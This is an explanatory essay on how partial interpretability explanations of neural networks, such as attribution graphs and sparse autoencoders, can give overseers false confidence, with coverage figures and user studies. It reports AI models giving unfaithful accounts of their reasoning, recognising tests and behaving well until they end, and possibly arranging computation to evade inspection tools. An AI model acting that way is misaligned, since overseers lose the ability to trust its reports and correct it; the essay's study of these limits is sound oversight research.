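# How partial explanations of neural networks can give overseers false confidence

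## Explanations, overseers and the argument for false confidence

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system behaves as it does. It can be a highlighted word in the input, a diagram of a mechanism inside the system, or a passage of reasoning the system wrote. Safety staff at AI companies, auditors, regulators and professional users such as doctors and credit officers see these accounts when deciding whether a system, or one of its outputs, is fit to use. The accounts nearly always leave something out. An incomplete account may make people more confident in a system without making them much better at judging it, so they may sometimes do worse than they would with no account at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, suggests that this false confidence may be the most insidious risk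 of the research.

### Why a network's weights do not explain themselves

Most current AI systems run on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron passes numbers to neurons in the next layer, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, the algorithm runs the network on a vast number of examples and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to improve it. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word of a text.

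Training a neural network produces a list of billions or trillions of numbers. The developers can print them all and still be unable to tell how a particular input led to a particular output. In ordinary software, an auditor can look for the line that rejects loan applicants below a certain income, but a network has no such line. It spreads information over many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so no individual weight has a meaning that the auditor could look up. Good test results don't show how a network reaches its outputs either. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical outputs by quite different computations, one of them sound and the other a brittle shortcut. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computation a network has learned.

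### Five kinds of explanation

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude, a language model from Anthropic, answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer to this question, or it might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital. An overseer who wants to know which of these happened could receive any of five kinds of explanation.

Input highlighting, also called input attribution or saliency, scores each part of the input by how strongly it affects the output. Here it would probably pick out "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The overseer would learn which words mattered but nothing about what the network did with them, and a model that had memorised the whole question could produce similar scores.

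A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity, meaning the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input. For example, they could train one to tell questions about Texan cities from questions about other cities. If the probe works, information about Texas is somewhere in the network, though the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents a neural network's internal activity using a few "features" from a large learned list. Its training penalises errors in rebuilding the original activity and the use of too many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so an overseer might see a feature labelled "Texas" activate on the Dallas question.

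A circuit is a small set of network components that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a particular behaviour. The usual test is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the network's internal activity with activity from another input and see what changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a closely related intervention on the Dallas question. Researchers found that features for Texas were active on the way to the answer. When they swapped these for features for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues find such circuits in *Circuit Tracing* by tracing the steps of a "replacement model", a more interpretable model that approximates parts of the original network.

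The last kind is text that the model writes about its own reasoning, often as a "chain of thought" before the answer. For Dallas, a line stating that the city is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin would match what Anthropic found inside the network. For the sum 36 + 59, Claude's explanation did not match. One path in the network computed a rough total while another worked out the last digit, but when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of mismatch as a safety problem, because models have also produced logical arguments for answers that came from a hint, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test always being "B".

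These explanations differ in faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs, and the text about carrying the 1 matches it poorly. Coverage is the share of a network's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. The Texas step looks faithful, since changing it changed the answer, but its coverage is small because even on short, simple prompts Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the total computation. Understanding that fraction takes a person a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. An explanation is partial when it leaves out some of the inputs, components or behaviour that a reader might take it to cover.

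### What an overseer can be confident about

An overseer is a person or body that decides whether people may use an AI system or act on its output. Overseers want different things from an explanation. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that developers use explanations to debug and improve a model, managers to justify its outputs to customers, and auditors and regulators to check that it complies with legal and ethical standards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some developers of the most capable models have also begun to use interpretability to supplement their tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is unclear how much the newer techniques offer beyond simple ones.

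Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as the behaviour of acting on its output. A doctor may distrust a diagnostic tool but still rely on it because the hospital has no other. Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Explanations can lead to either error. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives a list of the 20 most important inputs with numerical scores, cannot make sense of it, and ignores a model that would have substantially improved the bank's lending. Frequent agreement with an accurate system does not show good judgement, because someone who accepts every output will be right as often as the system is but will miss all its errors.

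False confidence is confidence in a system, or in one's understanding of it, that exceeds what the evidence supports. After the Dallas question, an overseer might be confident that "Austin" is correct, that Claude is reliable, or that they now know how Claude works. The first is confidence in an output, the second in a model, and the third in the overseer's own understanding. An overseer could confirm the answer with an atlas and still know nothing about how Claude works. Even with a complete account of the Dallas answer, a regulator would know very little about how the same model handles a request for medical advice. Explanations mostly concern one output or one behaviour, whereas auditors and regulators often have to judge the whole model.

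In an invented case from Martens and colleagues, a judge uses an AI system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The system predicts a low risk, and the explanation lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record as the most important features in the prediction. Because of that list, the judge throws out a plea agreement. The judge feels sure of having understood the system's reasons but has overlooked the prediction they explain.

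### The argument

The case that partial explanations can damage oversight has four premises:

1. Explanations raise confidence more than they raise the ability to judge.
2. Explanations of today's networks are partial.
3. The usual checks do not reliably separate true explanations from false ones.
4. Overseers act on the confidence they feel.

The conclusion is that a partial explanation can leave oversight worse than an admitted lack of one.

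In the first premise, the ability to judge means being able to tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones, or a safe system from an unsafe one. A feeling of understanding is much easier to get. Martens and colleagues describe an "illusion of understanding", in which people believe they understand a model's logic when they don't, and some experiments have found that explanations increase overreliance. However, Raees and Papangelis found mixed effects from explanations and other aids in their review of 22 studies. Because 20 of those studies tested novices, the premise may not hold for trained overseers.

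The second premise describes the present state of the research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of work on networks' internal mechanisms, found that this work was limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. A year later, Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. The methods also need major simplifying assumptions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a partial explanation may be enough for an overseer if it covers the mechanism that matters and if testing and monitoring of the model's behaviour cover the rest.

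The field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, a key difficulty is telling accurate explanations from stories that people have imposed on the network. Some highlighting methods are insensitive to the network's weights, although a true account of what those weights do would have to depend on them. Barez and colleagues warn that even after extensive experiments, several competing explanations can fit everything researchers have observed. A defender of the methods can reply that interventions are a far harder test than plausibility, because replacing the Texas step with California should not have produced "Sacramento" if that step had existed only in the researchers' minds.

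The fourth premise is that an overseer who feels they have seen a system's real reasoning has less reason to insist on other safeguards. Some people hope for this. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal article on AI in government, anticipates that overseers could in theory examine a system's actual reasoning, and suggests that paperwork burdens could be lifted for systems that pass both validated alignment techniques and interpretability analysis. The article acknowledges that current techniques give limited insight into large models, so this is a hope for the future, but it shows how an explanation could come to replace a procedure. The obvious objection is that official overseers work with rules, thresholds and several kinds of evidence, and that people's feelings about a system are a poor guide to how they use it.

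A partial explanation is still information, and someone who gave it exactly the weight it deserved would not expect to make worse decisions because of it. It does harm when people read too much into it and let it replace something better. Barez and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the 70% that nobody examined. An overseer with no report would know that they had no information about the model's internals, and might demand more testing, restrict the model's use or keep a person in charge of each decision. An overseer who takes the report to mean that the model is safe may drop all of these precautions.

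As an invented example, suppose outside testing would catch eight in ten dangerous models and internal analysis would catch three in ten. Using both would catch at least eight, but replacing the testing with the analysis would catch only three. Martens and colleagues reach a similar view about everyday business decisions, warning that a poor explanation could do more harm than a prediction with no explanation.

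Whether a partial explanation does harm therefore depends largely on what the overseer would otherwise have done. If an agency was going to approve the model anyway, without looking inside or running further tests, a partial explanation removes no safeguard and might even reveal a fault. The argument also depends on some of its premises more than others. Better checks would weaken it by weeding out false explanations, but a true explanation can still be partial and misleading. The argument would fail if overseers' confidence turned out to rise only as much as their ability to judge, or to have no effect on what they approve.

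## What makes an explanation partial, and what it is then worth as evidence

Partial explanations differ in what they leave out. Some cover only a few of the inputs a network could receive, some cover only certain components, and some describe the computation only approximately. An explanation may also be accurate for one network while people apply it to others nobody has examined. The circuit behind the Dallas answer is partial in all four ways.

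### Four ways of being partial

Anthropic's researchers trace circuits like the Dallas one in an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features are active on a single prompt and how they influence one another. Each prompt needs its own graph, and a mechanism that appears in one graph may be absent from another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it. The researchers found features for such planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have missed the plan.

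Attribution graphs also leave attention unexplained. A language model's attention layers move information from one word to another, and its other main layers process the information at each word. The replacement model imitates only the processing layers and copies the attention patterns from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active just after the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

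The replacement model makes errors even for the layers it imitates. The researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They then simplify the graph, typically keeping about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They also group similar features by hand under short labels. These labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check each feature against every sum. When they worked from examples of text alone, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

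A finding about one network may not hold for another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined four sizes of Pythia, a small language model, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed. Trott looked for attention heads (parts of the attention layers) that focus on the immediately preceding word. These heads emerged at about the same point in training across the runs, but their position in the network varied much more. A claim that such models develop these heads would therefore be more likely to hold for another network than a claim about where the heads are.

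Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same rhyme planning in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, using the same couplet but a different method (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). When they edited the plan from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model's rhyme changed in roughly half of their attempts.

### Partial is not the same as false

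A partial explanation can be true in everything it states, whereas a false one attributes to the network something it does not do, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. Adding the word "only" can make a partial explanation false. Claude worked out the state on its way to answering the Dallas question, but Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which bypass Texas. It would therefore be false to say that Claude reached the answer only by working out the state.

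An explanation with high coverage can still be false. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a replacement model could reproduce the original's activity perfectly on its training text but have learned a different way of producing it, and so might go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. An explanation can also be both partial and false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and the descriptions sometimes include invented details. For example, when the other model reads a text about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so the researchers look for claims that recur in the descriptions for neighbouring words and check them by other means.

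### When a simplification is true enough

An explanation can leave things out and still be good. Physicists explain gas pressure by treating molecules as points that do not attract one another. Real molecules have a size and do attract one another, but at ordinary pressures this hardly affects the result. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such idealisations can be "true enough", meaning that they are literally false but still give understanding because they depart from the truth in ways that do not matter for the purpose at hand. The same idealisation may fail for a different purpose. An engineer who wants to liquefy the gas cannot ignore the attraction between molecules, because it holds a liquid together.

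Elgin's standard separates two omissions that look alike on an attribution graph. When Claude adds two numbers, many of the active features represent only that the prompt is about numbers. The computation depends on them, but a reader who wants to know how Claude got this particular number loses little if the graph omits them. In the question about the war, the graph omits the step the reader wanted explained. The standard is especially demanding for an overseer looking for a hidden problem, because an omission is then harmless only if there is some reason to think the problem would not be in the omitted part.

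### What the coverage measures leave out

The most common measure of coverage is explained variance. It compares the activity that a tool rebuilds with the network's original activity:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activity ÷ variance of the original activity)

On the share of variance explained, a tool that always guesses the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score depends on the size of the errors, whether or not they affect the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. They chose one part for its influence on the words the model would produce, and it typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for the corresponding part of another concept, the other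 concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%. A tool could in principle reconstruct over 90% of the variance and miss the part that mattered most. It can also score well while recovering few of the model's actual features.

Reconstructing a network's activity is also much easier than understanding it. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a sparse autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in activity at one point in a network predicting which name should complete a sentence. The fifteen features the researchers had interpreted as carrying information about the names explained 30.7%. Someone who heard only the larger figure might think that people understood nearly all of the activity at that point.

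"Loss recovered" comes closer to measuring behaviour. Researchers put the rebuilt activity back into the network and measure how much worse it gets at predicting text, then compare this with the damage from removing the activity altogether. In an invented example, the network's prediction error is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the rebuilt activity and 8.0 when researchers set the activity to zero. The rebuilt activity prevents 4.8 points of the 5.0-point increase, so the tool scores 96%. If researchers replace the activity with its average instead of zero, the error might rise only to 4.0, and the same tool scores 80%. Researchers use both baselines. The measure is also an average over ordinary text, so a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts would barely affect it.

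A stricter test is to run the whole replacement model and count how often it predicts the same next word as the original. Errors build up from layer to layer, so small inaccuracies can change the prediction. The result depends heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a small model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from a narrow set of tasks. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer model agreed 50% of the time on a diverse set of prompts, after they had removed the easiest predictions. The models also differ, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

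Attribution graphs have two scores. The completeness score is the average share of the influence on each node that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that runs along paths with no error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of how well a tool rebuilds the model's activity. To measure how well the tool replaces the model's behaviour, the paper compares the overall outputs of the original and replacement models.

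### The figures that developers report

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is their own judgement and they call it difficult to quantify. Their published examples come from the successes, so a reader who sees only those examples would not guess how often the method fails.

In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues built a replacement for part of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. Their paper, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), reports the newest circuit-tracing figures. The table shows their results beside those of the Anthropic teams.

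| Model | Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | About 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues | Explained variance | About 78% |
| 18-layer model | Ameisen and colleagues | Completeness score | 0.80 |
| 18-layer model | Ameisen and colleagues | Replacement score | 0.61 |
| Three Claude models, including Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Explained variance at one layer, from descriptions in words | 60–80% |
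| Qwen3-8B | Zhuo and colleagues | Explained variance | About 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhuo and colleagues | Completeness score | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhuo and colleagues | Replacement score | 0.62 |

These figures are shares of different things, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns against treating them as interchangeable. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tool that rebuilt 78% of the activity gave its makers satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measures the share of a network's individual weights whose interpretation still holds on new text.

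The two scores for Qwen3-8B describe the same graphs, but 0.90 seems far more reassuring than 0.62. They differ because small gaps compound. If features carried 90% of the influence at every step, only about 59% of the influence along a five-step path would avoid error nodes (0.9^5). The lower score is the more relevant one for an overseer who wants to follow the model's reasoning from the prompt to the answer.

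The nearly identical replacement scores from 2025 and 2026 do not show that progress has stopped, because Zhuo and colleagues used about 1.2 million features, against 10 million for the 18-layer model, and studied a different network with different prompts. Their results suggest that adding features alone is an inefficient way to reduce what is left unexplained. Each doubling of the number of features cut the unexplained variance by about 11%, and if that trend continued, halving it would take roughly 76 times as many features. The unexplained share was small in the first few layers but around 40% in some of the middle ones. In Claude's attribution graphs, the more abstract concepts usually appear in the middle layers.

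Both Zhuo and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement models only on prompts where the original model had predicted the next word correctly, which is another restriction an overseer could easily miss. The scores therefore describe how well the tools account for a model when it is right, but overseers often need to know why it is wrong.

### What a clean inspection is worth

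To interpret a clean result, an overseer needs to know the chance that an inspection would catch a hidden problem, and none of these figures measures that. The following invented example shows how much the interpretation depends on this chance.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and researchers inspect the model's internals and find nothing. Out of 1,000 models with the same initial 10% chance, 100 would have the problem. If the inspection catches 90% of problems, it misses 10 of those 100, and the 900 models without the problem also pass. Ten of the 910 models that pass then have the problem, or about 1.1%. If the inspection catches only 25% of problems, 75 of the 975 models that pass have the problem, or about 7.7%.

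In general, if *p* is the initial probability of a problem and *c* is the chance that the inspection would catch it, then after a clean result:

probability of a problem = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

Both inspections produce the same report, that the researchers looked and found nothing. An overseer who mistakes the weaker inspection for the stronger one will think the risk is 1.1% when it is 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their own method found no problem, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

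The calculation assumes that the inspection never raises a false alarm. If it did, some sound models would fail too, and passing would be weaker evidence that a model was sound. An inspection that flagged 25% of sound models as well as 25% of faulty ones would leave the probability at 10%, because its result would not depend on whether the model was sound.

The other assumption matters when an overseer estimates the catch rate from coverage. Suppose researchers understand 25% of a network and would recognise any problem in that part. They would catch 25% of problems only if problems were spread evenly across the network. If just 5% of problems were in the part they understood, a clean result would be nearly worthless as evidence, lowering the probability of a problem from 10% to about 9.5%.

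Experiments on artificial data described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggest that sparse autoencoders recover frequently active features better than rare ones, and a hidden problem may depend on something rare. Strange inputs are also a weak point. When Ameisen and colleagues studied Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so they could not trace what had set off the refusal.

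### Partial evidence as one check among several

Still, 7.7% is lower than 10%. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies models' internal mechanisms, argues that partial evidence of this kind belongs among several imperfect checks. He doubts that interpretability will ever be highly reliable at showing that a very capable model is not deceptive. Testing from the outside also has deep flaws, since a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. An inspection that misses a great deal can still be useful if it provides some information and tends to fail in different cases from the other checks.

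How much a partial inspection adds to other evidence depends on whether it catches problems that the other checks miss. Suppose there is a 10% risk that a model has a problem, and the overseer has a behavioural test that catches 60% of problems and an inspection that catches 25%. A clean test result lowers the risk to about 4.3%. A clean inspection as well lowers it to 3.2%, provided the two checks miss problems independently. If the inspection catches only problems that the test would also catch, the risk stays at 4.3%. If it catches only problems that the test misses, the risk falls to 1.6%.

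Internal and behavioural checks measure different things, which is a reason to expect them to miss different problems. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. A behavioural test could easily miss this. But the two kinds of check can also miss the same problems. Testers are unlikely to try every strange input, and attribution graphs for strange inputs can consist mostly of error nodes. Nanda also raises the possibility that a capable model could learn to arrange its computation so that inspectors' tools cannot read it.

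Nanda's argument is stronger when an inspection finds something than when it finds nothing, because a positive finding gives people a lead they can check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. The descriptions were partial and might have been wrong, but the researchers used them to decide where to look.

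To judge how much weight a clean result deserves, an overseer needs to estimate the inspection's catch rate, and the practical way to do that is to plant problems and count how many the inspection finds. Interpretability research has moved some way in this direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team stopped aiming for complete understanding in favour of work it can test on concrete tasks connected to safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with access to descriptions of the model's internal activity were better at finding the root cause than the comparison agents. A catch rate from tests like these would apply only to problems that resemble the planted ones.

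## Feeling that one understands versus understanding

An overseer can know exactly how little of a network an explanation covers and still overrate what they have learned from it. The argument's first premise concerns this kind of mistake, and testing it requires measuring people's confidence separately from their ability.

Someone who understands a loan model can predict its decision on a new applicant, name the changes that would reverse that decision, and notice when a decision looks wrong. The feeling of understanding is an experience that people usually report as a number on a scale. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that people, possibly including scientists, often have one without the other.

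### Zippers and can openers

Many people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale and rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

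People's ratings of their own understanding fell. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the illusion. Later studies found the illusion in children and experts.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) makes the fall in ratings harder to interpret. It reports three experiments with 831 people in total. Participants who tried to explain one device also lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices they had not explained. In the second experiment, ratings fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the explained device and to 3.03 for the others. A control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell, from 3.56 to 3.37.

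Some of the fall in people's ratings therefore comes from rating themselves twice. Some of the rest seems to be a general loss of confidence, since failing to explain a zipper gives people no reason to lower their rating for helicopters. A test of what people can do is better evidence of understanding than a second self-rating.

### The same illusion with an AI system

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used both ratings and a test. Participants played private lenders assessing an AI system's predictions that borrowers would default. The system was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a neural network. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet used a form of input highlighting, with red shading for details that raised an applicant's predicted risk and blue for those that lowered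 it.

Forty people took part while supervised by video call, and 107 did so online without supervision. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the model's inputs.

| Stage | Online group, mean rating | Supervised group, mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | (no rating) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
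| After writing out how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions, most of which asked participants to predict the model's output for a new applicant. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so both had learned a little. Taking the test did not lower the online group's confidence, but seeing their scores lowered it by a full point. That is about five times the drop among the people who copied out the bedroom description, so repeated rating is unlikely to explain it.

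Chromik and colleagues also reported that some participants could follow the explanations, each of which covered the prediction for one applicant, but struggled to tell how typical the reasons were. Some drew general rules about the model from a few striking cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered.

The study does not fully establish the first premise, however, because everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations. The online group's ratings rose by 0.42 points once they had the shading, but their ability to predict the model may have risen too, and the study cannot show whether it did, or by how much. Some of the rise in ratings could also have come from spending more time with the predictions.

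### Explanations with little or nothing in them

Irrelevant material can make an explanation more satisfying, which should not happen if people value explanations for what they learn from them. Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good and some were circular, and some of each included neuroscience that had no bearing on the logic. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the neuroscience as mostly translating what participants had already read into jargon. People without advanced training still preferred the explanations that included it.

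Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and replicated the finding that added neuroscience makes explanations more appealing, whether the explanations are good or circular. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a study of 322 people, found that longer explanations were also more satisfying. But in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, a preregistered study of 430 people with varying expertise, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found a much weaker effect than the original. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones. In an earlier classroom exercise by the same team, students gave their highest ratings to good explanations with no added neuroscience. The effect is probably real but modest, and it does not stop people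 from telling good explanations from bad ones.

In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook (2013) reviewed the evidence and found little support for the once-common belief that brain scans are especially persuasive. In experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, adding brain images to neuroscience text made explanations no more convincing than the text alone. If such images were especially persuasive, that would be worrying for anyone who shows overseers pictures of a network's internals.

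In 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave people a prototype AI system that recommended meals. One group received real explanations, one received "placebic" explanations that conveyed no information about how the system chose, and one received none. The placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to those of the real ones. The laboratory study was small and could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two, so it is better evidence that empty explanations can produce some trust than that they produce as much as real ones.

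### A display of a chatbot's internal activity

Unlike the experiments above, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used a display that came from inside a neural network. It was one of the first studies to show such a display to ordinary users. The team at the MIT Media Lab recruited 80 people in the United States and asked them to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character.

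The display predicted the chatbot's personality from the model's response to that prompt. For each of eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the researchers had a small Llama model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate and to be detached. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, *b*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. They then took the activity *a* at the end of a participant's prompt and calculated how far it pointed in that direction:

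score = (*a* · *b*) ÷ ‖*b*‖

The rescaled scores set the lengths of the wedges in a circular chart. The chart was a partial explanation because it used eight directions in one layer of the network and did not use the conversation that followed. It was also uneven across traits. When the researchers generated prompts calling for a trait at five different strengths, the intended strength accounted for 73–90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

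All participants first predicted their chatbot's traits and rated how much they trusted it and how well they could anticipate unintended behaviour. Then 42 of them saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and revise the prompt before answering further questions.

| Measure | Without chart | With chart | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
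| Trust after the chat (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |
| Reached the desired character (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |

The difference in trust was just under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence about predicting unintended behaviour in general (*p* = .525) or harmful behaviour in particular (*p* = .440), where *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chart had no effect. Their finished chatbots also had similar trait scores. Yet people who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

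Karny and colleagues think the chart built trust by letting participants see how a prompt affected the model. They also think it did not make participants overconfident, because participants felt no better able to predict the chatbot. They describe this as support for informed consent. They suggest that the designs did not change because the task was too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot, and because people need more than one short session to learn to use such a chart.

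The people with the chart ended up trusting their chatbots more, although those chatbots scored much like everyone else's and the people felt no surer of what the chatbots would do. This is close to what we would expect if the first premise were true. Still, a chart that shows no toxicity is a reason to trust a chatbot somewhat more. It matters more whether trust rose when a chart looked good and fell when it looked bad. This may have happened for one participant, who had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that honesty was not a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

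Both readings assume that the chart raised trust, and the evidence for that is thin. Of the ten listed comparisons of questionnaire answers, only the one for trust after the chat had a *p* value below .05. If the comparisons were independent and the chart did nothing, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such result, though this figure is rough because the comparisons overlap. More importantly, the group with the chart already reported slightly higher trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .437).

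The study also did not test whether the chart made anyone better at predicting a chatbot. Participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, typically expecting more empathy and honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated, but they made these predictions only before seeing the chart. The study also measured their accuracy against the chart's own scores, not against how the chatbots behaved in conversation.

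### Why an explanation might feel like more than it is

One proposed cause is fluency, meaning that people who find an explanation easy to follow think they have mastered the subject. Chromik and colleagues worry that simple accounts of a complex model have this effect, but they did not compare easier explanations with harder ones. Fluency does not explain the results of the neuroscience experiments well, since extra length and jargon hardly make a text easier to read.

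People may also confuse levels of understanding. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that someone who can name the main parts of a system tends to assume they know how the parts work. People may similarly mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* provides direct evidence of this second confusion, since people claim less understanding when the question is framed in terms of mechanism. An overseer who has seen a feature labelled "Texas" could make either mistake.

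A third possible explanation is that checking takes effort. In the loan study, the online participants explored the explanations for 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 minutes for the supervised group. The online participants made larger errors on the test but were more confident in their answers. This fits the idea that people who avoid the effort of checking keep their illusions longer. But the supervised group came from a university mailing list and the online group from a crowd-work site, so the groups differed in more than effort.

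An explanation may also make an AI seem more competent, or give people a reason to shift responsibility to it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in an experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI system set up to be wrong half the time. About half also saw which details of the car had influenced the advice. Afterwards, all participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

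People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible. People with either belief were more likely to abandon a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong one. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived transparency had an indirect effect on these mistakes of 0.211 through trust in the AI's competence and 0.217 through its perceived responsibility. The direct effect was −0.255, which suggests that transparency also helped people resist bad advice. The net effect was 0.173, towards more mistakes.

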